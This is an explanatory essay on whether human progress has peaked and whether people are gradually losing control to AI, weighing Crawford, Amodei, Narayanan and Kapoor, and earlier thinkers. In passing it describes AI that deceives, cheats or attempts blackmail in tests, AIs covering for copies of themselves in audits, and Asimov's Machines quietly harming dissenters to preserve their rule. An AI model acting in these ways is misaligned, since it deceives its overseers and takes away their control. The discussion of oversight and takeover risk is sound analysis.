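# Has human progress peaked, or are people gradually losing control to machines?

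## What the question asks

People have long asked whether human progress has peaked and whether they are gradually losing control to machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made both questions urgent. AI is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, planning, programming and now a good deal of scientific research. Some people expect it to advance knowledge and prosperity further than before, with humans still deciding what goals it serves. Others think the human part of progress is over or nearly over because machines will make the discoveries from now on. A third group worries more about power than discovery, and expects people to lose their say over the economy, culture and the state little by little, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

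The two possibilities in the question are independent, although the "or" presents them as alternatives. People can keep or lose their say in how their society runs whether or not it is growing richer. Progress and control therefore need separate definitions before evidence about them is of much use.

### Progress

Progress is lasting growth in knowledge, technical ability or human welfare. People use the word for all three at once, but a peak would look different in each.

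Knowledge seldom shrinks, because records outlast the people who made them. A peak in knowledge would therefore usually mean a peak in the rate of discovery, with fewer new findings each decade until there were hardly any. But AI might go on finding and proving things that no person can follow, in which case results would keep accumulating after human understanding had peaked.

Technical ability is what a society can make or do. It peaks when the best that anyone can achieve stops improving. Individual skill is a poor measure of it. Few sailors can now navigate by the stars, yet ships arrive more reliably than when most officers could.

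Welfare is how well people live, including their health, income and safety. Unlike knowledge, it can fall quickly, as in a war or famine, and it can fall even while science advances.

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them effectively. It is clearer to treat this separately from welfare. Some philosophers would count the freedom to run one's own life as part of welfare, and there is a case for that, but any loss of control would then be a loss of progress by definition, and we could not ask whether people might gain comfort while losing influence.

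### Control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. Much of the writing on AI risk instead treats "loss of control" as a failure to restrain an AI system. The paper starts from what people want to get done, and gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry even after a great harvest. Its definition excludes goals that physics forbids, such as travelling faster than light, and goals that only luck could achieve, such as winning a lottery. It also excludes whatever would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. Control can belong to a person, a company, a loose community such as the world's mathematicians, or humanity as a whole.

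They set four requirements for being in control, and a town's food supply illustrates each one. Suppose the town's goal is for all its residents to have enough to eat each day.

The town must be able to set goals and change them. If a flood closes the main road, the town can no longer get fresh vegetables by Thursday, and somebody has to change the goal to having enough rice and tinned food for a week. If the council cannot meet, or the town keeps waiting for the vegetables, it has already lost some control, even if its warehouses are full.

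It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Shopkeepers count their stock, they or their software decide what to order, and lorries deliver it. Each delivery changes the stock, so they count again. The shelves can empty because the stock figures are wrong or because a lorry breaks down.

Another requirement is capacity, which Chin and colleagues borrow from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Under his law of requisite variety, a system can reach its goals only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it meets. Speed matters as well as size, since a warehouse holding a month's food is little help if opening it takes five weeks. Capacity also depends on what a system will do in practice, so a reserve that no official has permission to release adds nothing.

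Last, the goals of the system's parts need to fit the goal of the whole. The supermarket's owners want profit and the driver wants to get home, and neither has to care about feeding the town as long as pursuing those goals feeds it. In a shortage these goals can stop fitting, because a wholesaler may earn more by holding food back. The town then loses control of its food supply, even though the wholesaler still fully controls its own business.

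Control can fail at one level of such a system and hold at another. When one bakery's oven breaks, the baker loses control of the morning's bread, but the town still eats. If every shop orders through the same software and the software fails, the town loses control too, even if nobody gains it. Chin and colleagues express this formally as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. The function can return "yes" for a goal and "no" for one of its sub-goals, or the reverse. Any claim that control has been lost therefore has to specify who lost it and at what level.

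The reverse case matters more for AI. An automated system might order, price and deliver the town's food so well that the shelves are never empty. Over the years, the local wholesalers could close, until nobody left in the town knew how to run the supply. The residents would still control their daily shopping, but they would have lost control over what the system is for, because they would have no way to get different food or a different supplier if they wanted one.

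The definition is weak here because it lets whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. A town that had stopped wanting anything the system did not already offer would therefore seem to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by treating a drift away from someone's deeper values as a mismatch of goals, but that helps only if the deeper values themselves have not changed. This is one reason to ask about agency as well as control, since people can get what they want without having formed those wants themselves.

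No one ever has complete control. Goals are uncertain, control loops have faults, no system can handle every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through other people hands some control to them. Yet a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. The sensible question is how much control people have, and whether they could recover what they lose.

### Four outcomes

Because progress and control can move separately, there are four broad outcomes, and each of the main positions on AI belongs somewhere among them.

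| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress continues** | AI extends progress and people stay in charge. Machines may do most of the research, so that the human part of progress has peaked, while people still choose its aims. | Relative disempowerment: people live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. Successionism, the view that machines may acceptably take over from humans, approves of a version of this. |
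| **Progress ends** | Stagnation: new ideas become too hard to find and AI does not help enough. A deliberate halt to AI or to technology in general could also end here. | Absolute disempowerment: people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs. Collapse or extinction would be the extreme case. |

The claim that the human part of progress has peaked is the hardest to place, because it could be true whether or not people stay in control. It belongs in the upper left if people go on choosing what the machines work on, and in the upper right if they don't. Absolute disempowerment is also hard to place, because it ends progress in human welfare, but machines could keep improving their technology without us.

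Either outcome in the right-hand column could come quickly or slowly. A sudden takeover is a short, recognisable event in which AI systems seize power, despite resistance or before anyone can resist. In a gradual loss, people hand over one decision after another for reasons that make sense at the time, and no single handover causes them to lose control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster, and that people could still survive and prosper materially under it. They also argue that delegation alone does not establish such a loss of control. People who can still overrule a system, replace it or revise the institutions around it have not lost control merely by relying on it.

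### A question older than computers

In the oldest version of losing control to machines, people still live comfortably. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's new theory to engines and clocks. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that their usefulness to people drove this evolution as natural selection drives that of living things. He thought each improvement that let a machine regulate itself brought it closer to succeeding humanity. He expected people to become "what the horse and the dog are to man", and "probably" to be better off for it, since owners generally treat their animals kindly.

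Butler's tone is mocking, but his letter makes a real argument that the machines would be kind, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He saw the weakness in this argument, since machines were already helping to make machines. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that the servitude had begun. In modern terms, his test for control was whether people could still reverse course.

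Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took Butler's worry seriously almost a century later. Butler's machines had only power, but those of Wiener's time also did some thinking and communicating. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could escape effective control just by being faster than its makers, even if it was no more intelligent. People might understand what it was doing only after it had finished, too late for criticism to be useful. He cited checkers (draughts) programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener compared the human position to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. In the loop that Chin and colleagues describe, this would be a failure of sensing that leaves the power to act intact.

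Wiener therefore warned that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A factory set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped production. Wiener also rejected as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new scientific powers, the better.

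The British statistician I. J. Good connected the two halves of the question in one argument. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for what people now often call the singularity.

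Quotations of the famous phrase tend to drop its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. On Good's argument, human invention ends whether or not that condition is met, but it remains open whether people keep control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that handing all scientific and technical problems over to machines might lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings, a problem researchers now call alignment.

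"The Evitable Conflict", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), imagines machines that do have that aim and pursue it well. In 2052 four great computers, the Machines, run the world economy, and famine and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear. A canal falls two months behind schedule, and a steel company produces too much. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief official, tours the regions, and his deputies tell him there is nothing to worry about. One calls the Machine "just a laborsaving device", moments after explaining that his people feed it data and follow its instructions. Another calls it only a tool.

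Byerley suspects sabotage by business leaders who resent taking the Machines' orders. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the Machines expect disobedience and allow for it, and that they make the errors deliberately, to do slight harm to people who might turn the public against them. They have concluded that humanity's good requires their continued rule, so they protect it, and they keep quiet about it to spare people distress. Nobody starves, and no deputy notices that anything has changed. The system works very well, but humans can no longer choose another one. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future and had always been at the mercy of economic and natural forces.

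### Did people ever have control?

The engineer Edward Lee makes a serious case for Calvin's reply in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021). He argues that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. He rejects "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design. After forty years of writing software, he came to think that his tools and the culture that received his products had shaped the outcome more than his decisions had. In his view, engineers supply the mutations in an evolutionary process, and the technologies that spread are the ones that are good at spreading. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that builders of fishing boats in Brittany copy the boats that come home, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee also finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

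He is largely right about design. No one planned the internet as it now is, and there was never a time when humanity directed its inventions, so any loss of control has to be measured from a low starting point.

But his conclusion depends on a demanding idea of control, in which somebody must intend and direct the whole outcome. By that standard, no government or parent controls anything. If control means setting attainable goals and reliably reaching them, people have often had some, even all together. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it has been slowly recovering. Lee himself concedes at the end that people can nudge the process, as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. But someone who sees where a supertanker is heading, chooses a better course and nudges it round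 does control it, in the only way anyone ever could. People can still lose this kind of control, even though it is only partial.

Lee's evolutionary picture may even strengthen the worry. The sea determined which boats survived, but fishermen decided that boats were for catching fish, and could decide to stop. Lee also suggests that teenagers shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. In both cases people did much of the selecting, and their preferences mattered because technology could spread only through them. Chin and colleagues argue that AI has begun to change this, as recommendation systems and text generators become the main filter on which ideas reach people. If AI systems also come to do much of the designing and buying, technology will keep evolving, but human preferences will have less and less influence on what gets selected. That would be a change even if Lee is right about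 the past.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now work as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, either alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, and they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use AI. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together provided 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software, according to an estimate that Chin and colleagues cite. Methods for making these systems do what people intend, and for checking that they do, are still imperfect.

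## The case that AI extends progress and people stay in charge

Past technologies have mostly given people more power over their surroundings, and optimists about AI expect it to do the same. In the fast version of their case, AI pushes growth and discovery well beyond anything in history, and people move from doing the work to directing it. In the slow version, AI is about as important as electricity and takes decades to spread through the economy, which gives people time to decide how to use it. In both versions, society becomes richer and people still run it.

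### A fourth age of growth

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, divides the history of economic growth into three ages in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the age of farming, and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. An economy takes about 7,000 years to double at a hundredth of a percent a year, and 23 years at 3%. If the pattern continued, a fourth age would bring sustained growth of 10% or more, and the world economy would double every seven years or faster.

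Only a technology as basic to production as tools, farming or engines could do that, and Crawford thinks AI is the best candidate. Engines took over much of the world's physical work and helped with most of the rest, and he expects AI to do the same for mental work. Industrial machines transformed the world even though they still cannot do every physical job that people do, or even every job that horses did. Likewise, AI would not have to surpass people at everything. Cheap, reliable and plentiful intelligence would be enough, because much invention comes from trying things out. Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the light-bulb filament, and Selman Waksman's team screened more than ten thousand strains of microbe to find streptomycin and other antibiotics. AI could do far more searching of this kind.

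A labourer exerts about 100 watts, and the average American uses about 10 kilowatts, as if 100 servants worked for each person day and night. He estimates that Americans will have 100 mental assistants each as well by 2037. One estimate puts the human brain at about a petaflop (a million billion calculations) per second. Another puts Nvidia's installed chips at 3.9 million times that in late 2024, doubling every ten months. If the US has 40% of them, it has about 1.6 million brains' worth. A hundred for each of some 340 million people would be 34 billion, or about 22,000 times as much, which would take a little over 14 doublings, or twelve years. This only counts calculations, and a petaflop of chips may do more or less useful work than a brain.

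Growth would speed up because the supply of workers would no longer limit it. Economists usually model output as depending on technology, capital (such as machines and buildings) and labour. In a model without labour, output is A × K, where K is capital and A is total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its inputs. Capital can produce more capital without the twenty-year wait for a new generation of workers.

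Three ages are too few to establish a law, and the simplest curve through them cannot hold forever. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, Y, then dY/dt = aY², and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Crawford acknowledges this and expects some limit to intervene. Earlier changes were slow; farming spread by about a kilometre a year, and horses were still pulling ploughs two centuries after the first steam engines. He thinks AI will probably take decades to transform most of the economy, because people still have to adapt it to each new job. He expects fast growth at the end of that period.

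### Humanity as a board of directors

Crawford expects that if AI does the work, people will manage it. A software engineer will lead a virtual team, a writer will edit virtual journalists, and a researcher will run a laboratory of virtual scientists. When AI can lead teams too, far more people will be able to run businesses, since a chief executive with AI staff won't have to recruit anyone or settle quarrels. When AI can be the chief executive, he expects humanity to be "the board of directors for the economy and the world." People will still be the owners, and will set the goals and judge whether the machines have met them.

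But a board that cannot follow the work governs in name only, because it will approve whatever its advisers recommend. Here the advisers are the systems it is supposed to govern. Kulveit and co-authors, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and Crawford's figures show how that could happen. A hundred assistants working around the clock do 2,400 hours of work a day. An owner who spent eight hours a day checking it would have 12 seconds for each hour of work.

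Crawford answers that AIs can check other AIs. One can write a program while another tests it, or design a part while another simulates it and looks for flaws. Several can answer the same question and then debate their answers before a panel of AI judges. Such checking would be cheap enough that AIs could verify every reference in every published book. AI can also help people understand a world it is making more complicated, for example by guiding them through the legal system, which most people already cannot navigate without a lawyer. He warns against relying on one dominant model, because an AI might not report a copy of itself, or might pass it in an audit it should fail. The checking depends on having many different models, but three companies supply most of the models that businesses build on.

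This is a good answer for some questions. Directors of real companies rely on auditors instead of reading every invoice, and that works tolerably well if the auditors are independent and the directors know what a healthy company looks like. A second AI can tell the board that a bridge will stand, but it is much less help in deciding whether anybody needs the bridge, or whether the goals the board set ten years ago still make sense. Those judgements depend on the directors' own understanding, and they may have little left if they have not done any of the work for years. Crawford wants people to question the advice they get, look into details for themselves, and replace AIs that perform badly. Unless people design AI for active managers rather than passive consumers, he writes, "we may well be disempowered". His argument shows how people could stay in charge if they made the effort, but not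 whether they will make it.

### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers how much AI could speed up discovery. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. AI has already met one part of his definition by proving unsolved theorems.

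He doesn't think such a country would transform the world overnight. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five things that could:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
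- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, from the law on clinical trials to their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation needs.

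Intelligence can find ways around some of these in time. Better laboratory models of disease, for instance, could replace slow experiments on animals.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and he guesses that there is about one a year. They tend to be tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.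 He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments need several tries and each try takes time.

Clinical trials could slow medical progress from AI, but Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. Regulators could approve more effective treatments faster, as they did the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. He expects an end to most cancer and infectious disease, and perhaps a lifespan of 150 years.

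The weakness of this argument is that it relies on hindsight. It is easy to say that somebody could have found CRISPR sooner now that everyone knows where to look. A larger group of brilliant biologists would also have chased many leads that went nowhere, each using up laboratory time. So the tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says himself, though an informed one from a former biologist.

Other critics think he is too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without saying why. He does give a reason in a footnote to the essay, where he argues that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. By January 2026 he put more weight on this effect. In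 *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that AI is already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, and that one generation may be building the next by itself within a year or two.

### What Amodei fears

That later essay is about what could go wrong. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million geniuses appeared in one country. They might have hostile aims of their own. They might obey anyone, including terrorists, or help a dictator or a company dominate the world. Even if they only traded peacefully, they could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. The speed of change might also do unforeseen harm. He imagines people who are told by an AI what to do and say all day, and who live well but without freedom or pride in what they achieve.

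He takes the danger from AI systems' own aims seriously but doesn't think it is inevitable. Developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and attempt blackmail in tests. Still, he rejects the argument that training must produce a single-minded pursuit of power, because models pick up many different humanlike motives from human writing.

Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He notes that when machines do 90% of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and their wages may rise. When machines do all of it, as on modern farms, people move to other work. But he doubts AI will follow this pattern, because it is improving faster than earlier technologies did and covers so many mental skills that it will also be good at the new jobs. Developers also train each new model on whatever the last one couldn't do.

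Amodei's economic argument exposes a problem in Crawford's. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population as a whole. If ordinary people lose that leverage, he fears, a small and very rich group could control government policy. In Crawford's fourth age, the economy grows so fast because labour no longer limits it, which also takes away most people's bargaining power. Crawford's answer is that people will still be owners, but company boards answer to shareholders in proportion to their shares, and some people own almost nothing. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output, which would be about $600 billion today. By Amodei's figures, Elon Musk had already passed that, with roughly $700 billion. Such a concentration of power is different from humanity as a whole losing control, but most people would still not be in charge.

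Amodei proposes progressive taxes, better data on job losses, controls on chip exports to autocracies and limited regulation of AI companies. He says the economic measures would give people time until AI can help redesign markets. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He also argues that nobody could stop the technology, because others would build it anyway. His company is building it, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be true. He gives detailed reasons why discovery could speed up, but his confidence that people will stay in charge rests much more on faith in their character.

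### The slow version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think Amodei treats AI too much like a new species, in both his hopes and his fears. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change society in the way those did, through many separate human decisions.

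"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws. Each has its own speed limit, so models can improve suddenly without causing an equally sudden change in the economy.

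Narayanan traced this path for software in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk. The models came first. Then companies built coding agents on top of them, and programmers tried the agents and gradually found better ways to work with them. The slowest stage, in which the industry reorganises itself, has hardly begun. He speculates that each team might one day have software made just for it, and that there might be little need for software companies.

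Their main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power to every machine. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine, kept the rest of the factory as it was, and gained very little. Electricity's advantage was that it could deliver power wherever it was needed, so owners could arrange the whole building around the production line. To do that, they had to experiment with new layouts, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train people differently. Paul David found that the benefits hardly showed up in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

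Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow progress where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no use for spotting a case early. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because they could not safely learn through repeated crashes.

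But AI may not take forty years to spread, as electricity did, even if it goes through the same stages. AI can help a firm work out how to use it, whereas a dynamo couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Amodei adds that start-ups will either help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers.

### Why capability need not become power

Slow diffusion explains only why people would have time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, treats their argument about control as separate, and a reader could accept either argument without the other.

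Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but modern knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They expect people using AI to keep up in most areas, with exceptions such as chess, where speed of calculation matters so much that a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine.

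People who fear superintelligence worry that growing capability will give AI power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. They tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to align powerful AI with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capability from turning into power, by limiting what AI systems can do and where people use them.

If an AI system placed the orders for the town's food and a person had to approve each one, the checks would either become a formality or slow the system so much that a less careful competitor won. Narayanan and Kapoor list many controls that avoid this. The town could audit the system before it starts and every year after that. It could also monitor the orders and alert somebody when they looked strange. A fail-safe could repeat last week's order if the system broke down, and a circuit breaker could halt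 all buying once spending passed a limit. Under the engineers' rule of "least privilege", the system would have permission to buy food but not to sign leases or read residents' medical records. Orders could stay reversible for a few hours, and a simpler, more reliable program could monitor the AI system.

They rely less on training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model often lacks information about what its work is for. A persuasive email might be advertising or part of a fraud, and the model has only the email itself. It is safer to filter fraudulent mail and secure the accounts that criminals target.

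Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have reason to adopt such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among makers of self-driving cars, the careful Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that neither the market nor regulators made social media companies careful, because it is harder to trace a harm to a feed than a crash to a car. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about who will hold power.

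Deliberate misuse is another difficulty, because a criminal can use a new tool without first reforming an organisation. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the job market, but argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers are abnormal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about attackers. They still prefer to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting the best models would not protect anyone for long, since freely downloadable ones are only months behind.

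These controls apply to particular systems, so the town could have all of them in place, pass every audit, and still lose its wholesalers one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor think broad social harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power deserve more attention than rogue machines, but audits and circuit breakers were not meant to prevent those harms.

### How the predictions stand in late 2026

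In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025. The economic figures so far fit that prediction. In May 2026, US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But these figures don't yet refute Amodei, because he allowed up to five years for AI to disrupt entry-level work. The two forecasts won't clearly differ until towards the end of the decade.

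Programmers have taken up AI agents especially quickly, so software is the most advanced test. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a June 2026 essay that AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't". In his July talk, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging had only ever been about a third of the job. Engineers still have to work out what customers need and understand the software well enough to take responsibility for it. Every company he and Kapoor examined that had blamed AI for layoffs was also under financial pressure.

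The same talk offers a reason why firms still hesitate to let AI work unsupervised. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and always at the same tasks, a firm can give it those tasks. But if it might fail at any task without warning, the firm can hardly use it alone for anything important. Narayanan's team measured reliability by how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes, whether they recognise their own mistakes, and how much damage their failures do. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

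Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think elections are partly random, and that skilled people already come close to the best possible performance. Neither prediction has been settled, and the one about persuasion may not be for a long time, because a real test would mean talking people into harming themselves. In one published experiment, participants stood to lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

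Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improving AI is under the most strain. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He argued that a laboratory breakthrough would not put everyone out of work, since a new drug would still need years of trials. He also thought language models were good at tasks with checkable answers but nowhere near the great leaps of human creativity. In August his team reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. But the old mathematical problems that AI has settled test his view of creativity. Although his distinction can survive because proofs are checkable, it is hard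 to say that finding a proof that eluded mathematicians for so long took no creativity.

### Slow change can still go a long way

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every date, a change that takes forty years can still end somewhere that nobody would call normal. Amodei argues that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time", because AI will eventually be able to do everything. In an online discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, one reader doubts that "normal" describes a world where human chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI. A harsher critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

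Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never claimed to describe the end state. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. For the period they do describe, they expect work to shift as it has before. Once a machine does a task cheaply, that task loses value and people move to the tasks that remain. They think a growing share of jobs this time will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they have done it.

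Narayanan goes further in his talk, saying that if AI systems ever own companies and hire and fire people, the result will already be dystopian, however well the systems behave. He thinks people should refuse to let that happen instead of assuming it is inevitable and hoping the systems treat them well. This argument is mostly prescription, though he and Kapoor call their position "as much a prescription as a prediction".

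Whether people could hold to such a refusal depends partly on how many important tasks turn out to be like chess. If few are, managers who work with AI will outperform AI working alone and firms will have good reason to keep them, but if many are, a firm that insists on human managers will be at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that if a firm requires a person to approve every decision, either the approval will become a formality or the firm will lose to less careful rivals. People would then need the law to impose the refusal on every firm. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor say that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the US government bad at ordinary policymaking. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support.

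## The case that the human part of progress has peaked

Amodei, Crawford, and Narayanan and Kapoor all expect discovery to continue under human direction. People who say human progress has peaked disagree with them for different reasons. Some think discovery is running out, so even a very capable AI would find little of importance. Others think discovery will continue without humans. Successionists also expect machines to take over, and welcome it. Progress has to stop only if discovery runs out, and it could speed up if machines take over discovery.

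### Discovery may be running out

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress weakens the motive for further progress. According to reviews of the book by the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbrück, Stent traced progress to a "will to power", the desire to bend the outside world to one's own ends. People whose lives are insecure need power over events to survive, and they raise children who want it too. But progress makes life secure, and children raised in security develop less of this drive. Stent thought the drive had begun to decline in the nineteenth century, with industrial wealth and liberal democracy, and he saw the hippies outside his Berkeley laboratory as the future.

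He also thought the sciences had little left to do. Chemistry and biology had finite subjects and would soon run out of deep problems. Physics had no such end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims less clear. Mathematics could go on for ever, though perhaps not in human brains, which evolved for other purposes. Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in declaring some sciences dead because their subjects were finite and physics dead because its subject was infinite. That isn't really a contradiction, because a search can end when there is nothing left to find or when nobody can afford to continue.

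Dickerson's better objection is about motive. He imagined a scholar of hunting at the dawn of agriculture who laments that farmers pen up their animals and have lost the will to hunt. A few early farmers probably were idle in their spare time, but surplus food also allowed others to become full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. The scholar could not have guessed what people would want once they stopped being hungry, and Stent may have been in the same position. AI also changes Stent's argument, because mathematics no longer has to fit in a human brain, and if machines make the discoveries, progress need not stop when people lose their drive.

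The science journalist John Horgan made a narrower claim in *The End of Science* (1996), which is about "pure" science, the search for understanding for its own sake. His 1997 summary, *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, lists several limits. For example, relativity rules out signals faster than light, and chaos makes many events unpredictable. But Horgan thinks the greatest barrier is science's past success. Scientists already have a map of reality from quarks to galaxies, and a history from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. If both are essentially true, nobody can discover them again. The economist Noah Smith finds the same thought in the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who said there was only one system of the world to establish. In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), Smith argues that AI changes the outlook for science because it can do things that human researchers can't, even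 in groups.

Horgan expects most scientists to fill in details and the more ambitious to turn to what he calls ironic science, speculation that no experiment can settle. His main example is superstring theory, which describes particles so small that probing them directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around.

In *A Talk by John Horgan*, Horgan says the objection he hears most often is that physicists a century earlier also felt they had finished, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. This shows how easily people can feel they have finished, but not that another revolution is always coming. Geographers were right to expect more unknown continents in 1500, but would have been wrong to expect them in 1900.

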